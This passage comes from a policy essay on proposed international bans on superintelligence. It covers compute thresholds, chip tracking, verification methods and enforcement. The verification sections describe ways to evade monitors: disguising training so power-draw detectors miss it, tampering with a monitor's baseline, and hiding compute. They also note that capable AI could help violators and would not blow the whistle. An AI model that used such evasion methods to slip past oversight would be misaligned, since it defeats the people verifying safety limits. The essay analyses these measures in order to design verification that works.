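
The limits apply to each training run, and the definitions don't expressly add successive runs together, which leaves a gap. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of runs above 10²² FLOP, but a developer could carry out a series of smaller runs without asking for approval. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, avoids this gap by counting the original training and all later modifications as one total.

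### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on training runs is of little use if people can train in secret, so the draft also restricts chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. They couldn't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings, because chips that work together over a network count as one cluster.

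Suppose someone trains a model on 16 H100s that nobody monitors. Chips rarely reach their peak speed in training, so assume they manage 40% of it. Together they perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that speed, 10²² FLOP takes about 18 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about five years. The paper's figures are 7.3 days and two years because they are based on 50% of peak speed and a less precise kind of arithmetic that runs twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, a small hidden cluster could reach the lower limit in under three weeks but would need years to reach the upper one.

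This is only true while training methods stay the same. Researchers keep making algorithmic progress, which means finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, for instance by improving a model's design or its training data. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three every year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

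| Years of progress | Compute for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | About 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 67 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | About 7 days |

After three years the hidden run would still be illegal without approval, but it would take only about two months. After a little over four years it would require less than 10²² FLOP and need no approval. The rate at which the required compute falls is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that it halves every 5 to 14 months, so after three years the run might take from 12 days to ten months.

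The Technical Body could respond by cutting the limits threefold every year, but it would then eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The authors doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were, so they want to restrict research that makes training more efficient.

### Restrictions on research

Article VIII covers research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, more powerful or efficient AI chips, and new ways to make those chips. The Technical Body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host forbidden research. Developers whose training runs need approval could use only techniques on an official list, so an unfamiliar method in their code would be a sign that someone had broken the research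 rules.

The authors also worry about sudden advances. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, a model design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Another such jump could make the chip limit useless with little warning. Someone might also discover a way to build powerful AI that hardly needs specialised chips, and limits on hardware would not stop it.

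This part of the draft is much vaguer than the part on compute. One clause covers training methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed to develop superintelligence. Suppose a hospital researcher finds a way to train a diagnostic model with half the compute, and the method also works for other models. The draft encourages medical research, and halving the compute isn't obviously a dramatic reduction, but ten such discoveries together would cut the compute needed about a thousandfold.

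A division of the Technical Body, with a representative from each member country, would decide such cases. The draft could hardly list discoveries that nobody has made yet, but it leaves its hardest definition to a committee, so Ball's concern about officials with broad discretion applies to it as much as to the Statement on Superintelligence.

### Exemptions and a gradual start

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and industrial automation, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. The Technical Body could also authorise training above 10²⁴ FLOP for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations, unless a council member objected. Self-driving cars, Kaplan's example of a benefit that a ban would sacrifice, could therefore receive an exemption.

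The authors don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. In an earlier version, on If Anyone Builds It's website, MIRI advised against taking smaller steps first because it thought the situation was already out of hand. The November 2025 draft is more accommodating and sets out six stages as one possible path:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
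2. They open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and notify each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, including mass unemployment and concentrated power.
6. They apply the solutions and build superintelligence.

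The ban is therefore meant to end, though the exact conditions are left open. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) again describes a step-by-step route as only one way to reach the agreement, and suggests that a crisis or near miss might prompt governments to act quickly.

The timetable for chips is inconsistent. Article V gives governments 120 days to find all clusters above the limit and move them into monitored facilities, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest ones, those with 16 to 100 chips. A country could follow the appendix's schedule and still breach the agreement.

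### Thresholds in present law and in rival plans

Laws already in force also use compute thresholds, but a developer that crosses one takes on duties and doesn't have to stop. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and under the act's timetable the Commission could issue fines from August 2026. A developer may argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can extend the duties to models below the threshold.

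California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish safety information when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

A company that meets these duties may train a model of any size, so legislators can set the threshold roughly. If the EU's threshold is too low, some harmless models will go through unnecessary tests. Scher and colleagues fear that a threshold set too high in their draft could lead to everyone dying, while one set too low would prevent useful models from being trained at all.

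A bill in the US Congress is closer to their draft. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need its charter. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model to exceed that threshold, so the pause would apply from roughly the level that the 2023 open letter proposed.

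The bill's definition of superintelligence may cover much weaker systems than the word suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that this covers models already on sale. According to Stan, the bill's text sets a higher bar, requiring a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. An American law would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue, although the sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

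ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, relies more on forbidding dangerous abilities. Its main web page, *Superintelligent AI*, only calls for a prohibition. Under its more detailed 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, governments would for 20 years forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment, and would license the more capable models. Such rules could cover a small, efficient model that stayed under any compute limit, but they bring back the problems of testing for an ability and deciding what counts as AI improving AI.

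In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times Scher and colleagues' limit. He would also cap the computation used to run a model at 10²⁰ operations a second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Aguirre wants to keep AI as a tool, so he would apply lighter rules to systems that lack one of the three properties.

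| Training compute | Rule | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft | Inspection and approval |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues' draft | Ban |
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Risk management and incident reports |
| 10²⁵ FLOP or more | Sanders and Casar's bill | Pause until a new department sets rules |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Published safety information and incident reports |
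| Over 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's essay | Ban |

### Objections and the authors' replies

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, and end the United States' lead. They think these losses are justified because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and no other industry would be allowed to run a risk that high.

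This argument depends heavily on the 10% figure. Ball's estimate for an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people is 0.01%, a thousand times lower. Even if such a takeover killed all eight billion people alive, his estimate would imply 800,000 expected deaths, fewer than road accidents cause in a year. The 10% figure would imply 800 million. Counting future generations would make both losses far greater. Still, someone who shares Ball's estimate could reasonably reject the draft however well it was written.

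The paper acknowledges that restricting scientific research is "normally a bad idea" but says this case is an exception. It cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. It is still unclear whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

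Another of the paper's precedents, the United States' treatment of encryption as a munition until 1996, seems to count against its proposal, because strong encryption spread around the world anyway. AI methods resemble encryption more than bombs, since anyone can copy them and send them abroad. The paper's case doesn't depend on complete secrecy, however. It says that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. If this is right, a ban could slow progress a great deal even if some research continued in secret.

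Governments could also abuse the power to track chips, monitor training and question researchers. The paper argues that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence that gave them unrivalled power. It suggests narrow mandates, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

While the halt lasts, their draft avoids the monopoly Ball fears, because nobody could build superintelligence. That risk could return when the halt ends, and for that stage they suggest only a globally monitored project. Shared control is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because American and Chinese officials would have strong reasons to stop each other from cheating but much less reason to protect each other's citizens from surveillance.

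The last objection is that the halt could go on for decades. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. A five-year pause might or might not be enough, and leaders could end a long halt early. Some people who share their fears would prefer a shorter pause in which AI did much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might not be trustworthy enough to work on it.

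But a long halt also has a downside for safety. Researchers learn how to control capable models partly by experimenting on them, and some of what they learn makes the models more capable too. Article VIII could restrict that work, even though the halt is meant to give researchers time for it.

### Does the draft still come in time?

Scher and colleagues wanted to stop progress before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models couldn't do much to bring superintelligence closer. Inspectors could therefore focus on whether anyone was training a new model, and people could keep using existing ones mostly freely.

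A year later, by Anthropic's count, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work under human supervision. The paper says that once AI can "substantially automate" AI development, an agreement must control how people use models as well as how they train them. Although 26% is well short of full automation, it arguably meets that description. Brakel also treats this as a present problem and wants companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

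If the paper's condition has been met, its draft has a gap in enforcement. Members would have to prevent forbidden research by anyone in their territory, presumably including research done by AI. But enforcement relies on there being few researchers, whom officials can interview and whose jobs they can track. A company could instead run thousands of copies of an existing model on lawfully held chips and use them to look for better training methods.

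The wording of the research ban also has a gap. The commentary says the ban should cover improvements in how models run, but the article itself lists only training methods. The definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes prompting, which means giving a model better instructions. Developers could therefore try to get more out of old models by instructing and organising them better.

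Faster algorithmic progress would also make the chip limit ineffective sooner. If the pace doubled, the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold. The compute needed to match a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit would then fall below the 10²² limit in a little over two years, rather than four.

Under the draft's emergency measure, the owner of a cluster must switch it off if the Technical Body can't confirm that nobody is using it for forbidden activities. In its May 2026 summary, MIRI lists research among the activities that facilities must be able to rule out. Applied strictly, this rule could shut down much of the everyday AI use that MIRI promised to preserve.

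Negotiators might prefer to limit the computing power a developer may devote to AI agents that work on AI, or to bar the most capable models from such work. Inspectors would then have to know what a model was doing, not only whether its chips were training a new one. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, which inspectors could measure. It would be much harder to tell whether a model was fixing a shop's website or writing code for its successor.

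## How could anyone check that the rule is kept?

Most verification plans involve first finding the chips used for training, then checking what their owners are doing with them. A training run can't be photographed from space, but the chips are easier to find because they are expensive, come from a few factories and use a great deal of electricity.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Have companies described their use of chips truthfully? Does that use follow the rules? Are known data centres also doing work that nobody has declared? Does anyone own large numbers of chips that the inspectors don't know about? A violator has to get past the inspectors on only one of these, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. For example, if inspectors would catch 95% of cheating in known data centres but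 only 20% in secret ones, a careful government would cheat in a secret one.

Inspections also put secrets at risk, because a rival's inspectors might copy a model's parameters, training data and code, which are very expensive to produce. Inspectors therefore need to learn whether a company is following the rule without learning much else.

### Finding the chips that already exist

This step needs no new technology. Owners declare their chips, and inspectors visit the buildings, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), governments could start at once if they let foreign inspectors in. The inspectors would learn how many chips a country has and where they are, which could help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk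 when they told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

Counting declared chips won't reveal the ones an owner leaves out, so inspectors would also need sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell inspectors where it is. Epoch had located facilities holding only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones.

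Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. This would reveal only a rough location, and nobody would have to visit the owner's site. The method depends on a secret digital key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device reply instead. Most existing chips would need an additional processor to take part.

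### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, then check random samples at the buyers' sites until the owners destroyed the chips.

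Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking would be technically sufficient today. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, and a secret factory for frontier chips would be too big and complicated to build. But they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are likely to be the hard part. For example, TSMC would have to show its customers' orders to foreign officials, and China would have to let Americans into the factories it is building to escape American export controls. Their analysis also excludes consumer graphics chips. If developers learned to train dangerous models on those chips, inspectors would miss them.

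### Telling what the chips are doing

Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Inspectors could then see whether anyone moves or rewires the machines, but they would also need instruments to tell whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, because a rack looks the same in both cases.

The simplest check uses a power meter. Chips in a large training run calculate for a moment and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective one escaped detection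 in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also meant that a model needed roughly two to four times as much compute to learn the same amount. All the power data came from a simulation, so nobody knows yet how well the method works in a real data centre.

A test on real hardware followed in November. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded more than 23 hours of activity. Kimpson gave the detection software examples of permitted work only, and it raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training concealed among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. This has an advantage over giving the software examples of forbidden work, because a violator may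 invent a disguise that the examples don't include. Kimpson cites a study by Rahman and Tajdari in which a classifier that was 98% accurate in ordinary conditions detected only 43% of training under one such disguise.

The H200 result is impressive but narrow. The model had 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat this detector. The monitor also gave one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms at the same time, as they would in a large training run. Worse, an operator who tampers with the original recording of permitted work can blind the monitor without setting off any alarm. Inspectors could test the monitor by starting a training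 run themselves, but Kimpson found that a tampered monitor sometimes passes this test.

Neither experiment measured how much computation had taken place. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this leeway on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors with a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format.) In an actual trial, they hid 41%. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, and the operator accepted further restrictions, the most that could stay hidden fell to about 6%, which at a site with 100,000 chips equals the full output of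 6,000.

### Repeating the work and recording the traffic

To repeat declared work, an inspector would pick random segments of a training run. The company would supply the data, the code and the model as it stood at the start of each segment. The inspector would rerun each segment and compare the result with the model the company had saved at the end of it. The match would be only approximate, because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time, and a dishonest company might use that leeway to pass off results it never computed. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop tests for such fakes.

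This method requires a company's most valuable secrets, so it would have to be carried out somewhere both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre inside two layers of security. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, while the country under inspection would control the building around them, search everyone who left and block radio signals. The inspectors might be allowed to take out only a result of "pass" or "fail". No such centre existed when they wrote in mid-2025, and building one would be a useful early project because several other methods also need one.

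Inspectors must also know that the company isn't choosing what to show them after the fact. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of each message, a short string that would be completely different if anyone altered the message. Nobody can practically recover a message from its hash. The inspectors would keep the hashes, and the company would keep the messages. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes at random and have the trusted centre examine the corresponding messages.

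They wouldn't have to examine many. If a company had misreported a fraction f of its records, the chance of finding at least one false record in k random checks would be

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the company had a million records or a trillion. The company could watch the inspectors' cable to confirm that it carried only hashes. The device is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a few engineers could build a demonstration version in some months. It is meant to stop anyone getting the results of forbidden work out of the data centre unseen, but it wouldn't stop the work itself.

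A cruder option is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could easily carry the text of a chatbot's answers, but not the far larger updates that chips exchange in ordinary training. Inspectors could check this by looking at the cables, without seeing any code, and companies could comply by making small changes to existing equipment. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so any fixed limit would become less effective over time.

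### Checks built into the chips

In principle, the best place to monitor a computation is on the chip running it. Many chips already have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved basic software. That software could keep a signed record of every job. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run a test together while each keeps its own data hidden from the other. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

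Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions would withstand attacks by a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip, and in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in comparable Intel and AMD technology. Many hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. A country might also suspect that a rival's chipmaker had built in a back door. The findings date from mid-2025, so newer chips may be better, but trust between rivals would remain a problem.

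Designers could go further and make chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. This would let inspectors disable even chips they couldn't find. It would also give whoever issued the licences power over a large part of another country's economy, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Searching for sites that nobody has declared

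*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how nuclear inspectors combine accounts of declared material with site visits, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. AI inspectors could use all of these methods except environmental sampling, because computation leaves mostly heat rather than traces that a laboratory could find on a cotton swab, as it can with uranium.

Large data centres produce so much heat that they need conspicuous cooling equipment, which satellites can spot. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The table summarises their analysis by number of H100-equivalent chips. Its last column is for a job that needs 10,000 chips today, and uses the rate on which Scher and colleagues' draft relies, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a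 given ability.

| Chips | Power | What a satellite would see | When the job would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building that size | Now |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | In about 2 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | In about 4 years |

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They conclude that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as the amount of hardware needed shrinks. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training spread over many small sites, but finds that chip registries, whistleblowers, challenge inspections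 and intelligence would restore much of the coverage.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, uses about as much power as 20 American homes, day and night. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that utilities could almost always detect such a cluster if it had its own meter. Utilities have already dealt with similar loads. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at about 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate, each using about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power entering each part of the network with the amount billed to customers, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80%.

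Chips that share a large factory's electricity meter would be harder to notice, so inspectors would have to visit some buildings at random. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could conceal a 16-chip cluster. If 130 of them did, about 5,400 random visits over two years would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A larger secret project is easier to catch because it needs more sites. In the worst case Parshall considers, inspectors would need about 800 visits a year to catch a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 40,000 for 10²⁵. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Scher and colleagues set a lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size would need so few chips that inspectors would have to visit most of the candidate sites.

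Parshall also assumes that the inspectors can trust the meter readings and that nobody generates power off the grid. An American agency could probably trust the readings when looking for a private violator at home, but it could hardly accept China's readings as proof that the Chinese government was not cheating. Privacy is another obstacle. Sacramento's electricity utility gave police lists of heavy users to help them find cannabis growers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued.

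If a site looks suspicious, a government could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to an undeclared site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none of them used it in the convention's first 25 years. A wrong accusation is embarrassing, and the accused may make one in return. Making a fixed number of visits routine would reduce the political risk, because a request would no longer amount to an accusation.

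### Asking people

Any secret project involves people who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Inspectors could interview staff and check their accounts for inconsistencies. They could also offer rewards and protection to anyone who reported a violation. Both methods are cheap and have long been used elsewhere, and governments could introduce them sooner than almost any other measure discussed here. Keeping interviews to an agreed list of questions would limit the secrets that staff gave away.

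It's hard to say how well relying on employees to report violations would work. A government could restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal people and watch them closely. Employees in a police state would take a terrible risk by speaking up, and foreign inspectors' promise of anonymity might not reassure them. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet all relevant staff in person, so that a meeting would not single anyone out.

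Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission by recruiting informants, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. But an intelligence agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source. Smaller countries would have to trust what the United States and China said about each other, or build up their own intelligence services.

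### How much do several weak checks add up to?

None of these methods is reliable alone, so every serious plan combines them. Suppose a government starts a forbidden training run, and five checks each have a 30% chance of catching it. The 30% is invented, because nobody has measured most of these methods against a real violator. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss the run is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so together they have about an 83% chance of catching it.

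Independence is the doubtful part. The same ministry might supply the meter readings, draw up the list of buildings, escort the inspectors and brief the staff before interviews. One lie from that ministry could then defeat every check at once. Let c be the chance of such a shared failure. For each check still to catch 30% of violations overall, it must catch 0.3 / (1 − c) of them when there is no shared failure, and the five together catch

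(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − 0.3 / (1 − c))⁵].

| Chance of a shared failure | Chance that at least one check works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 70% | 30% |

In the last row, the four additional checks add nothing. Adding a sixth check of the same kind would help much less than replacing one of the five with one the ministry doesn't control, such as satellite images or foreign sales records. All five must also be able to catch the same violation, because five ways of monitoring declared data centres, however good, won't find a hidden one.

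Checks can also reinforce each other in ways the formula does not include. Kimpson and colleagues' power meter was nearly useless for measuring hidden computation until inspectors could also repeat the declared work. A government that wants to defeat a technical check usually needs engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal the evasion.

Whether 83% is enough depends on what the violator stands to win or lose. Parshall uses a rule from the theory of inspections, under which cheating pays if

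P × penalty < (1 − P) × gain,

where P is the chance of getting caught. At 30%, the threat deters only a government that values success at less than 0.43 times the penalty. At 83%, it works until success is worth about five times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance might well put it higher than that.

### Which demands could inspectors check?

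A halt to very large training runs is the easiest to check of all the measures proposed in the statements. A run at today's frontier occupies many thousands of chips for months, so it could be detected through satellite images, meter readings, sales records or reports from staff. The 2023 pause letter was therefore more practical on this point than its critics allowed, though six months would have been too short to set up most of the verification systems. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research and development, but they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

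To apply the Statement on Superintelligence, inspectors would have to test models. Confidential computing might one day prove that the model they test is the one the company uses, without revealing its parameters, but the tests themselves would still have the same weaknesses.

Limits on recursive self-improvement are much harder to check, because a power meter can't distinguish AI research from other uses of a model. Inspectors would have to read what the system was asked and what it produced, which is among the most secret material a company has. They would also need to know about every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. This could work for a company's most advanced internal model, but not for one whose parameters anyone can download.

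A slower pace is also difficult to check. Inspectors would need access to a company's unreleased models. They would also need an agreed way to compare them, since METR's estimate for Anthropic varied widely with the method.

Research ideas are even harder to check, because a better training method can fit on a sheet of paper. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their research ban. Inspectors might notice the large experiments used to test an idea, but small ones would look like any other computing. Inspectors could realistically hope to stop big organised research programmes, but not a few people thinking up new methods.

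### Would very capable AI weaken the checks?

As AI does more of the research, fewer people are in a position to report a violation. A project that once needed several hundred engineers might need only a few managers and some technicians to maintain the machines, and AI systems don't act as whistleblowers. Capable AI could also help a violator find flaws in security hardware, disguise its work better and develop training methods that need fewer chips.

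Inspectors could also use AI. A system that both governments trusted could read a company's secret records inside a sealed computing centre and report only whether the company had broken the rule. That could make limits on recursive self-improvement far easier to check, because the AI could go through millions of internal tasks that human inspectors would not have the time or permission to see. The governments would first have to agree on a system that neither had secretly trained to favour itself.

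Developers might also train AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a few years of research could probably achieve this for the models of that time, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A government determined to cheat could try to remove this behaviour through further training, though the people who did so would be potential witnesses.

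For now, AI probably weakens verification more than it helps. Interviews and whistleblowing schemes are among the few methods governments could introduce quickly, and they lose value as projects need fewer people. Possible replacements, such as trusted computing centres and tamper-proof monitors, still need years of work. Baker and colleagues don't think any agreement could keep a given AI ability out of reach forever, because chips and training methods keep improving. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems closely enough that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

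## What could be done about those who break the rule or never join?

Detecting a violation helps only if someone can then stop it or penalize the violator. How hard that is depends on who must be stopped. A company that breaks its own country's law faces courts and police with power over its staff and buildings. A government that signs an agreement and then cheats has no such authority above it, although the other members can at least insist that it keep its promise. A government that never joined has made no promise, and its laboratories could still build the systems that members have agreed not to build.

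### Companies that break national law

On 24 September 2026 Aguirre listed measures he thought every country should impose immediately. Companies would need a licence to develop a system and another to release it, and would have to guarantee that it was safe and controllable. They would be liable for harm, and their executives could face criminal charges if the harm was significant. Countries would halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement, and would bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets.

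Licensing is the most useful of these tools for a ban because it applies before anything has gone wrong, whereas liability applies afterwards and can't recover more than the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage, a little less than the world's annual output. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the expected payout is at most $10 billion, so the owners bear about a hundredth of the risk they create. Liability would also fail if AI killed everyone, because no one would be left to bring a claim. Compulsory insurance would make companies more careful about smaller accidents, but no insurer could cover a $100 trillion loss.

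Criminal penalties affect the people who make the decisions, however much money their company has. In Aguirre's version, executives would face charges only after their systems had caused significant harm. For a ban on superintelligence, it would make more sense to treat unlicensed training itself as the crime. Sanders and Casar's bill, which would jail violators, comes closer to this.

Current penalties are much lighter. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company that expected to earn hundreds of billions by being first might treat either fine as a business expense.

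The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Market exclusion is the one penalty that countries without AI laboratories can impose by themselves, although losing customers in Kenya would hurt OpenAI far less than losing those in Europe. Exclusion would do little about a model that a company uses only internally.

All these penalties depend on a government that wants to apply them. A government that sees its leading laboratory as a national asset may overlook a violation or secretly encourage one, and other countries then have to deal with the government itself.

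### What would deter a government?

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if others catch it, compared with keeping the agreement. If p is the chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Cheating doesn't pay when this is negative, which means that

p > G / (G + L).

This is the inspection rule Parshall uses, solved for the chance of detection. Inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching the violation when the prize equals the penalty, and a better than 99% chance when the prize is 99 times the penalty.

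The formula assumes that a government loses its prize once others catch it. But it might refuse to stop, accept the penalty and finish the project. Let s be the share of discovered projects that other countries manage to stop. The condition becomes

p > G / (s × G + L).

If others can punish a project but never stop it, s is zero, and even certain detection would not deter a government that values the prize more than it fears the penalty. The table shows how much the others would have to achieve.

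| Prize compared with penalty | Detection chance needed if others stop every project they discover | Share of projects they must stop if they discover all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0% |
| 4 times as large | 80% | 75% |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 89% |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 99% |

Better inspections raise the chance of detecting a violation. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, on-site inspectors could make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as an aircraft taking off in front of a control tower. That may be true of declared data centres, but secret ones are harder to find.

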